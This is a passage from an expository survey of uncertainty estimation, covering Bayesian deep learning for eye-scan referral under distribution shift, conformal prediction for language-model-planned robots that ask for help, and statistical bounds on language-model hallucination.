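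A doctor should probably see both patients, and only entropy flags both. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) uses entropy because chance and ignorance can both lead to a wrong diagnosis. Leibig and colleagues used the standard deviation across their 100 passes and found entropy worked about equally well.

The choice between entropy and mutual information can matter more for detecting foreign images. Raina and Schmah took a network already trained on a large image collection and adapted it to 5,000 small colour photographs. Given one familiar photograph and one picture of a texture, entropy was higher for the texture 97% of the time, but mutual information was higher only 56% of the time. An ordinary network's entropy was higher for the texture 96% of the time, so averaging over the posterior added almost nothing.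 Averaging helped much more when the network was trained only on 500 handwritten digits. Bayesian entropy was then higher for a picture of clothing than for a digit 83% of the time, compared with 52% for an ordinary network's entropy.

### Referral on familiar scans

Researchers judge these systems by a referral curve. They sort the test scans by uncertainty, refer the most uncertain share to a doctor and measure the error rate on the rest, then repeat this for every share. If uncertainty is unrelated to errors, referral is random and the curve is flat. If the uncertainty scores ranked every error first, a system with a 10% error rate would have no errors left after referring 10% of its scans. The curve depends only on the order of the scans, so halving every uncertainty score would leave it unchanged. A good curve therefore doesn't imply good calibration.

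Leibig and colleagues trained networks on scans from a public competition with 35,126 training images and 53,576 test images. On the harder task of detecting even mild disease, accuracy was about 87%. Referring the most uncertain 20% of cases raised accuracy on the rest to about 90%. For 1,000 patients, there would be about 130 errors without referral, 104 after referring 200 patients at random, and 80 after referring the 200 with the most uncertain predictions.

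With dropout off, the same network's ordinary output was a much worse guide to which scans to refer. On the mild-disease task, using it to refer up to about 30% of scans did worse than referring scans at random. A Gaussian process on the network's last-layer features performed as well as dropout when no scans were referred, but fell behind once referral began. This may be partly because Leibig and colleagues used a crude approximation after a better one failed to converge.

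Many of the most uncertain scans were cases that a doctor would also find ambiguous. They were often near the border between the two classes, and many came from patients with one healthy eye and one diseased eye. At one threshold, scans from these patients made up nearly 20% of those referred but only about 8% of the rest, even though the network received one eye at a time.

The method also worked on Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 scans not used in training. Leibig and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen diseased scan receives a higher disease probability than a randomly chosen healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, referring 30% of the scans raised the AUC from 95.5% to 97.8%. But Messidor was an easy test of how the method handles a change in data, since the networks performed better on it than on the competition's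 test scans.

The networks did less well at recognising images that weren't eye scans. Leibig and colleagues ran 49,101 everyday photographs through them, and the uncertainty values overlapped considerably with those for real scans. A separate detector, which measured how well a second network could reconstruct each image's features, clearly distinguished the photographs from the scans. Dropout uncertainty was good at finding difficult diagnoses, but a clinic would need another check for unusable images.

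### The 2019 shift benchmark

Most early evaluations used test data that resembled the training data. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues made the first large comparison of how well uncertainty estimates hold up as data change, in *Can you trust your model's uncertainty?* (2019). They tested ordinary networks, temperature scaling, ensembles of ten networks, dropout and variational inference, including versions of the last two applied only to the last layer. The data included photographs, news posts and 37 million records of online advertisements. They damaged the photographs in 16 ways, at five levels of intensity.

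Accuracy and calibration worsened with every method as the damage increased. Good calibration on undamaged images was a poor predictor of calibration on damaged ones. Temperature scaling worked well for small changes, but its calibration error rose sharply for larger ones. On the advertising data, the probabilities it produced under shift were less accurate than the uncorrected ones.

Ensembles did best on most measures, and five members were enough to get most of the benefit. When Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, neither accuracy nor calibration improved under moderate to heavy damage, so size alone does not explain the ensembles' advantage. A likelier explanation is that separately trained networks make different errors on damaged images. Averaging cancels some of these errors and lowers confidence where others remain. In the news test, only the ensemble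 was consistently more uncertain about posts on new topics than about familiar ones.

Networks with uncertainty only in the last layer often did worse than ordinary networks on damaged photographs. Kristiadi and colleagues' theorem about last-layer uncertainty concerns inputs infinitely far from the training data, so it does not cover these photographs. Variational inference did best on handwritten digits, but this ranking did not carry over to larger problems, where the method was hard to train.

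### Scans from another country

Band and colleagues applied this kind of test to eye scans. They trained networks on the 35,126 US scans to detect moderate or worse disease, then tested them on 42,670 other US scans and 2,929 scans from India. The Indian scans came from different equipment and a different patient population, and were visibly noisier. Each ensemble had three members, and dropout used five passes per network.

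| Error rate on the scans kept | US: none referred | US: 50% referred | US: 70% referred | India: none referred | India: 50% referred | India: 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 11.4% | 4.1% | 3.5% | 13.8% | 12.4% | 14.6% |
| Dropout | 9.1% | 2.6% | 1.9% | 13.2% | 11.9% | 11.8% |
| Dropout ensemble | 8.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 9.7% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 12.5% | 7.6% | 9.9% |
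| Mean-field ensemble | 12.2% | 4.6% | 3.3% | 13.0% | 6.3% | 6.0% |

The dropout ensemble was the best method on US scans. Among 1,000 US patients it would make 84 errors, and referring the most uncertain half would leave 11, compared with 42 for random referral. Among 1,000 Indian patients it would make 124 errors, and referring the most uncertain half would leave 60, compared with 62 for random referral. Its uncertainty was almost useless for choosing which Indian patients to refer, even though its error rate before referral was only four percentage points higher than for US patients.

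A developer who looked only at the AUC without referral would have missed this problem, because the dropout ensemble's AUC was higher in India (94.1%) than in the US (92.5%). After the ensemble referred 70% of the Indian scans, its AUC on the remaining ones fell to 62.3%.

After that fall, among the scans about which the system was most confident, it gets at least about 21% of either the diseased or the healthy ones wrong, wherever the cut-off for a positive diagnosis is. A diseased scan and a healthy one are in the right order whenever the diseased scan lies above the cut-off and the healthy one lies below it. The AUC is therefore at least the share of diseased scans that the system classifies correctly multiplied by the same share for healthy scans. If both shares were above 79%, the AUC would be above 62.3%, so at least one of them must be 79% or lower.

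Unfamiliar scans did not generally have higher uncertainty either. An Indian scan had higher entropy than a US scan only about 40% of the time, so a threshold that refers half of the US scans would probably refer fewer than half of the Indian ones. A clinic might see its referral rate fall and conclude that its new patients were easier to diagnose.

Mean-field inference was among the least accurate methods on US scans, but it gave the most useful uncertainty estimates on scans from India. An ensemble of mean-field models reduced the error rate there from 13.0% to 6.3% when it referred half of the scans. A developer relying on US test data would have chosen the dropout ensemble instead.

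Band and colleagues also chose each method's settings using 733 labelled Indian scans, without training on them. Accuracy and the usefulness of referral both improved significantly. This suggests that a modest amount of local data can help a lot, but a developer must know where the system will be used before collecting it.

### Severe disease missing from training

In a second test, Band and colleagues trained the networks only on 33,545 scans with at most moderate disease, then tested them on 3,524 scans with severe or proliferative disease. Because every test scan showed disease, every error was a missed case.

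| Method | Missed: none referred | Missed among those kept: 50% referred | Missed among those kept: 70% referred | Chance that a severe scan has higher entropy than a familiar one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 25.6% | 6.8% | 1.4% | 44% |
| Dropout | 13.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 35% |
| Deep ensemble | 25.5% | 10.2% | 3.0% | 57% |
| Radial mean-field ensemble | 45.6% | 42.0% | 39.4% | 80% |

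Referral worked well here for most methods. Severe disease often looks like a stronger form of moderate disease, so what the networks had learned still applied. Dropout missed 13.6% of the severe cases without referral, and almost none among the half with the lowest uncertainty.

The radial method, a variant of mean-field inference, was the best at recognising severe scans as unfamiliar but the worst at diagnosing them, missing nearly half of the severe cases. Dropout was the best at diagnosing severe scans and was usually right, but it was the worst at recognising them as unfamiliar because it usually had lower entropy on them than on familiar scans. A hospital that chose its system by how well it detected unfamiliar scans would have picked the radial method.

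These percentages assume that the system refers half of the severe scans. In practice it would apply one threshold to all patients, most of whom have mild disease or none. Dropout's entropy was lower on severe scans, so a threshold that referred half of the ordinary patients would probably refer fewer than half of the severe ones and leave more of the missed cases unreferred.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

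More recent work has not produced a method whose uncertainty reliably rises on unfamiliar inputs. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, compared six methods on three artificial data sets with known true probabilities. All six were reasonably well calibrated on ordinary test data, but none of the four deep-learning methods, which included dropout and an ensemble, consistently became more uncertain away from the training data. This weakness appeared even on simple problems, though Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond these data sets.

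They also explain why good calibration and caution can conflict when data are scarce. If s out of N similar patients have a disease, a simple Bayesian estimate for the next patient is:

probability = (s + α) / (N + 2α)

A larger α represents a stronger prior belief that the probability is near 50%. After a single patient who has the disease, the estimate is 100% with α = 0, 67% with α = 1 and 52% with α = 10. Grefsrud and colleagues define perfect calibration as being right on average over repeated samples, and only α = 0 achieves this, even though it gives complete certainty after one patient. With 900 diseased patients out of 1,000, all three estimates are between 89% and 90%, so the choice of α makes little difference when data are plentiful. A developer who chooses α by calibration on common cases will therefore have almost no evidence about which value is best for rare ones.

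Tangsali and colleagues got more encouraging results in engineering simulations, where they trained networks to predict the airflow around fastback cars. Dropout, an ensemble and a Gaussian-process last layer were all generally more uncertain where their errors were larger. When the Gaussian-process version was given notchback and estate cars, its uncertainty was concentrated around the rear, where their shape differs from a fastback's. But the ranking of the methods varied with the data set and the measure of success, as it did for eye scans.

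Laplace approximations have become practical for larger networks. In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) find the few directions with the highest curvature without constructing the full matrix H. They apply this method to a network with about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete.

Edeling and Coveney also changed how strongly the data count. Under the ordinary Bayesian rule, β grows in proportion to the number of training examples, so the variance in these directions shrinks. If the prior variance is 1 and each example adds 1 to βλ, the variance falls from 0.5 after one example to about 0.001 after 1,000. They base β on the average loss instead, so it doesn't grow with the amount of data. With this change, three directions were enough for their 90% intervals to cover 90% of held-out measurements.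 Under the ordinary rule, the intervals covered only about 60% even with 50 directions.

This deliberately departs from Bayes' rule by giving the evidence less weight, treating 1,000 examples roughly as if they were one, whereas a cold posterior gives the evidence more weight. Edeling and Coveney also added directions until the intervals reached the desired coverage on held-out data, so the intervals may not reach that coverage for a different kind of concrete. Highfield (2026) writes in *How Science Works* that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's false statements.

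In the doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, Miani (2026) uses a posterior with no variance in directions that would change the network's predictions on the training data, and a variance of one in all the others. Networks drawn from it agree, at least approximately, on the training data but may disagree elsewhere. Miani reports state-of-the-art calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs for large models. But the directions that the training data leave undetermined also made Izmailov and colleagues' Bayesian average fail on corrupted photographs, so a posterior of this kind may be better suited to flagging unfamiliar inputs than to making predictions.

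### Is Bayesian deep learning worth the cost?

Sceptics argue that Bayesian deep learning takes a lot of computation, lags years behind the best ordinary systems and guarantees nothing about the larger system around a network. Some researchers in the field make similar criticisms. Miani writes that, at scale, Bayesian deep learning "over-promises but under-delivers", mainly because learning a distribution over the weights takes more computation than learning a single set of weights. Band and colleagues concluded that existing methods fell short of their promise to make deep learning more reliable.

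Defenders of Bayesian deep learning think its critics judge it by the wrong measure. In *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers focus too much on accuracy with large image and language data sets, and neglect uncertainty, scientific data and systems that keep learning or choose which data to collect. They expect Bayesian methods to help in all these areas, but acknowledge that the methods still face serious challenges.

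The extra computation is a weak objection for eye scans, since 100 dropout passes took a fifth of a second on 2017 hardware. It is a much stronger objection for the largest language models, where an ensemble of five would multiply the already enormous cost of training. Edeling and Coveney's million weights are also very few compared with such models.

Defenders of Bayesian methods are right that accuracy is an incomplete test. The dropout ensemble still classified about 88% of the scans from India correctly, and Band and colleagues saw the failure only when they examined its uncertainty. But that result also counts against the defenders, because uncertainty is supposed to be the strength of Bayesian methods. Their case is better supported when data are scarce, as in Raina and Schmah's test with 500 digits.

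The objection about whole systems is the hardest to answer, because making one component Bayesian doesn't solve problems elsewhere in the system. A posterior over a network's weights doesn't describe a faulty camera, a badly chosen threshold or a doctor with too many referrals. Information about uncertainty can also get lost between components, as it did in Uber's test car.

A hospital can still check the combined effect by measuring errors on its own patients. If it labelled 733 scans, as many as Band and colleagues used for tuning, and the system referred half, about 366 would remain. If 12% of those were wrong, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 15%, well above the 2.2% expected from the US results, which would be enough to detect the failure in India. But about half of all samples that size would include no one with a condition that affects one patient in a thousand.

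## Robots that ask for help: conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, uses labelled examples from the place where a system will work to list the answers the system should treat as plausible. It limits how often the right answer is missing from that list, even if the model's own probabilities are badly wrong.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied the method to robots whose actions a language model plans. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The instruction is ambiguous, and the wrong choice could start a fire. Their system, KnowNo, works in four steps:

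1. The language model writes four different candidate actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, which gives a probability for each.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a fixed threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks the right option or stops the robot if the right one isn't on the list.

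The multiple-choice format avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on sentence length. The threshold comes from 400 example scenarios, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label with the right answers.

### Setting the threshold

KnowNo uses the simplest version of the method, split conformal prediction. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate α and then proceeds as follows:

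1. Take n labelled examples that played no part in training the model.
2. Give each example a score that is higher the worse the model did. In KnowNo, the score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input, include every answer whose score is at most q.

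The probability that the resulting set contains the right answer is its coverage. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the standard guarantee:

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose there are nine calibration examples, with scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.90, and the acceptable error rate is 20%. Then k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth-smallest score is 0.62, so the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 38%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 48% and the metal bowl 40%, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives one of them 85%, only that bowl remains and the robot acts.

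The proof assumes only that the nine calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally probable. This is true, for instance, if all ten are drawn independently from the same distribution. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. The set misses the right answer only if that score is above the eighth-smallest calibration score, and so ranks ninth or tenth. This has probability 2/10, so coverage is 80%. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage.

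This argument holds even if the model is inaccurate. A poor model gets high scores on the calibration examples, which loosens the threshold, so more answers stay in the set and the robot asks for help more often.

The guarantee is useful only with enough examples. With nine scores and an acceptable error rate α of 5%, k would be 10, but there is no tenth score, so the threshold is infinite and the set always includes every answer. A useful threshold takes at least 1/α − 1 examples, which is 19 for an error rate of 5% and 999,999 for one in a million. For very rare failures, conformal prediction therefore needs data on a similar scale to the zero-failure bound.

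The 80% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Coverage varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points for sets of nine examples and less than 2 for sets of 400. Ren and colleagues allow for this by calibrating for a higher coverage than their target, so that the chance of drawing a calibration set that falls short is only 1%. For a target of 85%, they calibrate for about 89%.

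### Success rates and requests for help

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's preferences, with a target of 75%, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. They compared it with an uncalibrated rule that adds options from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold, chosen to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation.

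| | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food: KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food: uncalibrated rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food: never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen: KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen: uncalibrated rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen: never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help greatly increased the share of correct plans, and KnowNo achieved this with fewer questions than the uncalibrated rule. In the sorting task, it still needed help at least once in 92% of trials, partly because the experiment deliberately hid some of the person's preferences from the robot.

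When Ren and colleagues replaced the kitchen robot's language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%. The rate of requests for help rose from 67% to 86%, as the theory predicts for a worse model.

The kitchen robot completed 76% of its tasks, below the target of 85%. The guarantee covers the choice of plan. It assumes that the robot can carry out the plan, that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly, and that the person answers correctly.

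In a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot meets next, so the steps aren't exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks and score each task by the step where the right action has the lowest probability. If the right actions in a three-step task have probabilities of 90%, 70% and 45%, the task's score is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. The coverage guarantee then applies to all the steps of a new task together. If they had calibrated each step separately for 90% coverage, the prediction sets would include the right action at all three steps only about 73% of the time, assuming independent errors.

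Whole tasks must still be exchangeable with the calibration tasks. They were in these experiments, because the team drew both from distributions it had specified. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration examples in its user's home, but those examples would not support a guarantee in another home.

Later work addresses how often the robots ask for help and the assumption that they execute actions perfectly. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trains the language model itself to produce smaller sets. The training penalises keeping a wrong action in the set alongside the right one. Calibration follows as usual, so the guarantee still holds. In a simulated grid world, robots trained this way asked for help less often than robots with other kinds of training. The paper also reports good results on physical robots in tasks and environments that differed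 from the calibration data, but the guarantee doesn't extend to those.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their system samples several possible movements, predicts the result of each with a learned simulator, and has a vision-language model judge descriptions of the results, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If several options remain, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements, which also provides new training data. They report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods without calibration. But the system depends on the simulator, and a wrong prediction can still make the chosen movement fail.

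Conformal prediction can also be used to detect failures while a robot is working. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes a detector whose alarm threshold is set using successful runs of familiar tasks, and tests it on unfamiliar ones. Calibrating on successful runs limits false alarms but not missed failures, and the limit applies only to tasks like those in the calibration data.

### Ninety percent overall, zero in the tail

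Coverage is an average over inputs, so, like average calibration, it can be high even when the system always fails on one group of inputs. Suppose a robot has 1,000 tasks, of which 50 involve unfamiliar appliances. If its set omits the right action in all 50 of these and in 50 of the other 950, coverage is 0% on the unfamiliar tasks, 94.7% on the rest and exactly 90% overall. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example: a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of all patients but for none under 25.

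The robot might not even ask for help on the 50 unfamiliar tasks. Suppose the language model assigns a probability of 97% to a wrong action and 2% to the right one. Only the wrong action passes the 38% threshold from the earlier example, so the robot carries it out without asking. Conformal prediction moves the threshold but doesn't change the model's probabilities, so it doesn't make the model any less confident in a wrong action on a rare input.

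The guarantee also counts two kinds of error together, although one is much more dangerous. When the right action is missing from the robot's options but several wrong ones remain, the robot asks for help and a person can stop it. If only one wrong action remains, the robot takes it without asking. A 10% error rate could consist entirely of this second kind of error.

Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that when inputs vary continuously, no useful method can provide a 90% guarantee at every input for all possible distributions. Such a guarantee would solve the problem of rare groups. Barber and colleagues restate the result for predictions of a number, where the average length of the interval would have to be infinite at almost every input. Angelopoulos and colleagues compare a method with this guarantee to one that ignores the data, includes every possible answer 90% of the time and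 returns an empty set otherwise.

The reason is that a finite data set can't rule out a rare exception. For any input x and any answer y, however absurd, there could be a second world identical to ours except that one input in a billion is exactly x and always has the answer y. In that world, a method with the guarantee must include y in its prediction set for x at least 90% of the time. But 1,000 training examples have at most a one-in-a-million chance of containing the exception, so the method almost always receives the same data in both worlds. It must therefore include y almost as often in ours. The same argument works for every other answer, and the exception can be as rare as we like.

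This obstacle is similar to the one that prevents any test from verifying calibration at a single input. It also affects well-behaved distributions, because a method that must be safe for every possible distribution has to give uninformative answers even for a simple one.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would help, such as 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of the population. If the groups can be any set of inputs, essentially no method does better than raising overall coverage until the guarantee holds even when all the errors fall in one group. The overall error rate can then be at most 10% of 5%, or 0.5%. For groups as rare as one in a thousand, it can be at most 0.01%, which takes at least 9,999 calibration examples and would probably produce prediction sets so large that the robot almost always asks for help.

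### Separate thresholds for named groups

Coverage within groups is practical if the developer names the groups in advance. The method then calculates a separate threshold for each group from that group's examples. Those examples are exchangeable with one another, so the same proof applies within each group.

For 90% coverage, every group needs at least nine calibration examples. If a group makes up one in a thousand inputs, the developer needs about 9,000 random examples to find nine, or must search for them deliberately. A group with fewer than nine gets an infinite threshold, so the robot always asks for help, which is a sensible default. As with multicalibration, the guarantee doesn't cover groups that nobody thought to specify.

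Developers can also define groups by the right answer. An eye clinic could calibrate on diseased scans alone, so that "diseased" stays in the set for at least 90% of patients who have the disease. This limits missed cases even if the disease is rare, but the remaining 10% could include every patient with an unusual form of it.

### Reweighting for a known shift

Exchangeability fails when the mix of inputs changes. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by giving each calibration example a weight:

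w(x) = frequency of x in use / frequency of x in the calibration data

The method gives more weight to inputs that have become more common when it calculates the threshold. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on NASA measurements of aerofoil noise. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the measurements when the inputs had not shifted, but only 82.2% when they had. The correct weights raised coverage to 90.8%. Weights estimated from unlabelled inputs, using a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones, gave 91.0%.

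The price is a smaller effective sample:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose the share of rare inputs rises from 0.1% to 10%, as in the earlier example of a new hospital. Among 10,000 calibration examples, about ten are rare and get a weight of 100, while the other 9,990 get a weight of 0.9. The correction therefore reduces the effective sample size by more than 90%, to about 925, and the new threshold depends heavily on the ten rare examples.

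Guarantees for a particular calibration set can be even more pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which inputs in one small region become 21 times as common while the rest stay about as common as before. Any bound that scales with the largest weight is then as weak as if the whole calibration set were 21 times smaller.

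*KMM-CP* (2026) states two conditions for reweighting. The relationship between inputs and outcomes must stay the same, and every new input must be of a kind that the calibration data could contain. The first condition can't be confirmed from unlabelled inputs. The second excludes exactly the inputs that are new in the strict sense, for which the weight would be infinite. One of Tibshirani and colleagues' classifiers sometimes gave a probability of 100% that an input was new, so they capped the probability at 99% to keep the weights finite. The cap makes the calculation possible, but it also hides that the calibration data may contain nothing comparable.

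### Adjusting after each answer

If the right answer becomes known after every prediction, a system can correct its threshold as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep a working error rate a, which determines the current threshold, and update it each time:

new a = old a + γ × (α − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With a target α of 10% and their step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next set larger, and a success raises the rate by 0.05 points.

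This gives the right error rate in the long run with no assumption about the data. If the working rate falls below zero, the set includes every answer and can't miss, so the rate rises again. If it exceeds 100%, the set is empty and must miss, so the rate falls. The total of all adjustments therefore stays within fixed limits, so misses can't permanently run above or below the target. If the working rate starts at 10%, the observed error rate after T predictions differs from the target by at most 181/T, which is one percentage point after 18,100 predictions. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock-market volatility. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, it kept coverage near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, which a fixed threshold failed to do.

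A long-run average offers little protection when a robot could start a fire. If the allowed error rate starts at 10%, there could be 23 misses in a row before the set includes every answer. A larger step would react faster but make the sets fluctuate more. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) found that several online methods performed poorly after a sudden change, while its own method, which also revises past predictions, stayed close to the target. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies Gibbs and Candès's update to robots that plan with a learned simulator. All these methods make corrections after an error has happened, so they suit frequent, minor mistakes better than rare, irreversible ones.

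### Coverage and posterior probability

The 90% coverage of a conformal set means something different from the 90% probability of a Bayesian interval. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that the Bayesian probability is conditional on the observed data and holds under the model's predictive distribution. Conformal coverage is a frequency over repeated draws of the data. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) proves that the two approaches coincide only in exceptional cases.

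| | Bayesian posterior | Conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | Realizability and a suitable prior | Exchangeability |
| What the 90% describes | This input, given the data and the prior | An average over inputs and calibration sets |
| Bad model, same mix of inputs | The probability may be wrong | Coverage holds, but sets may be too large to be useful |
| Good model, different mix of inputs | The probability can still be right | Coverage may fall |

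The earlier example of a straight line fitted to one measurement illustrates both failures. If the true curve levelled off, the line's prediction at x = 3 was much too high and much too certain. Held-out measurements spread between 0 and 3 would expose the error, and conformal prediction would widen the intervals. If all the held-out measurements were close to x = 1, the conformal intervals would stay narrow and still miss the true value at x = 3.

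Despite the impossibility result, a Bayesian can make a statement about a single input because the prior gives hidden exceptions very little probability. This is an advantage if the prior is right, but the data can't justify this part of the prior, because they would look the same whether or not such an exception existed.

Either method's assumption can fail without warning. In the aerofoil test, the ordinary conformal intervals were as long after the shift as before it, even though they missed almost twice as often. Exchangeability is easier to check than realizability once the system is in use and the right answers come in. If the sets really have their target coverage of 90%, the probability that 18 or more of the first 100 miss is only about 1%. But 100 cases will usually include none from a group that makes up one in a thousand inputs.

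Developers can combine conformal prediction with a Bayesian posterior, because conformal prediction works with any score. They can divide each held-out error by the posterior's standard deviation and use the result as the score. The intervals are then wider where that standard deviation is larger, and their average coverage holds even if the prior is wrong, as long as the data are exchangeable. Whether the interval is wide enough on a rare input still depends on the prior.

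## Language models and rarely seen facts

People often ask language models about facts that appeared only once in the training text, or never. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations.

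### Counting what a sample has missed

The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, measures how much a sample has missed:

P(the next item is new) ≈ number of items seen exactly once / number of observations

If 200 of 1,000 observations are of items that appear only once, the chance that the next observation is something new is about 20%.

This follows from putting the 1,000 observations in random order. The last one is new exactly when its item appears nowhere else in the sample, so it must be one of the 200. Every observation is equally likely to come last, so the chance is 200/1,000. The chance that the 1,001st observation is new is almost the same. Like conformal prediction, the argument requires exchangeability but no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It gives the total probability of all unseen items but doesn't identify them.

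### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to derive a minimum rate of false statements for base models. A base model has learned only to predict text and has had no further training as an assistant. Their proof assumes an idealised setting:

- Each training document states at most one fact, and documents are independent draws from a distribution that never changes.
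- The training text contains no false statements.
- Plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

The last assumption limits the result to arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. A model can work out systematic facts, such as 17 < 252,395, from rules.

Calibration here concerns how often the model generates each statement. If we group statements by the probability that the model generates them, each group's total probability should match its share of real text. Kalai and Vempala proved that, with high probability:

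hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

If that share is 20%, about 20% of the facts in new text would be missing from the training data. A model that only repeated its training facts would generate them too often, so it would be miscalibrated. A calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability to unseen statements, and almost all of those are false.

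Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that receive questions and can say "I don't know". They compare generating statements with the simpler task of classifying statements as true or false, using a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones. A language model can do this task by accepting every statement whose probability is above a threshold. Its error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, minus miscalibration and a small correction. If 20% of true birthday statements never appeared in training, a classifier that rejects everything unseen gets 10% of the mixture wrong, and doubling that gives 20% again.

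For birthdays, with one right date and 364 wrong ones, their bound after N training examples is:

error rate ≥ share seen exactly once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

With a share of 20% and 100 million examples, a perfectly calibrated model must err at least 18% of the time. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 90 percentage points, which makes the bound useless. Kalai and colleagues also proved that, given enough data, a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to 20%, so the bound can't be much higher.

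In this argument, the model makes its errors on people whose birthdays never appear in its training text. Birthdays that appear exactly once are used only to estimate how many such people there are. Country capitals appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

A model can give a false answer even when its probabilities are right. For a birthday that wasn't in the training data, an ideal posterior gives each date a probability of 1/365, which correctly represents ignorance. If the software then draws one date at random and states it as fact, the answer will probably be false, and the reader won't see how uncertain the model was.

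Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple language models trained on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows the hallucination rate to be lower than the share of facts seen once because miscalibration also rose. Deliberately miscalibrating the models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made them more likely to produce those facts and reduced hallucination by up to 40%.

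### Ways around the bound

A model that can abstain can avoid the bound. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text because people rarely write like that. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough, since a calibrated base model would produce the phrase about as often as it appears in the text and still invent answers the rest of the time.

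Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved under the same main assumptions that even an uncalibrated model will, with high probability, hallucinate if it makes any statements outside its training data. A model can avoid this only by repeating known facts or abstaining, and abstaining means answering fewer questions.

The most questionable assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that this would make discoveries almost impossible, although language models have contributed to new results in mathematics. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but don't confirm or rule out. If every statement on the frontier has a 50% chance of being true, a model that draws from it makes one discovery per false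 statement on average. In experiments on materials and DNA sequences, models trained on data with more once-seen facts made more discoveries. Suppressing every unseen statement would therefore also suppress useful hypotheses.

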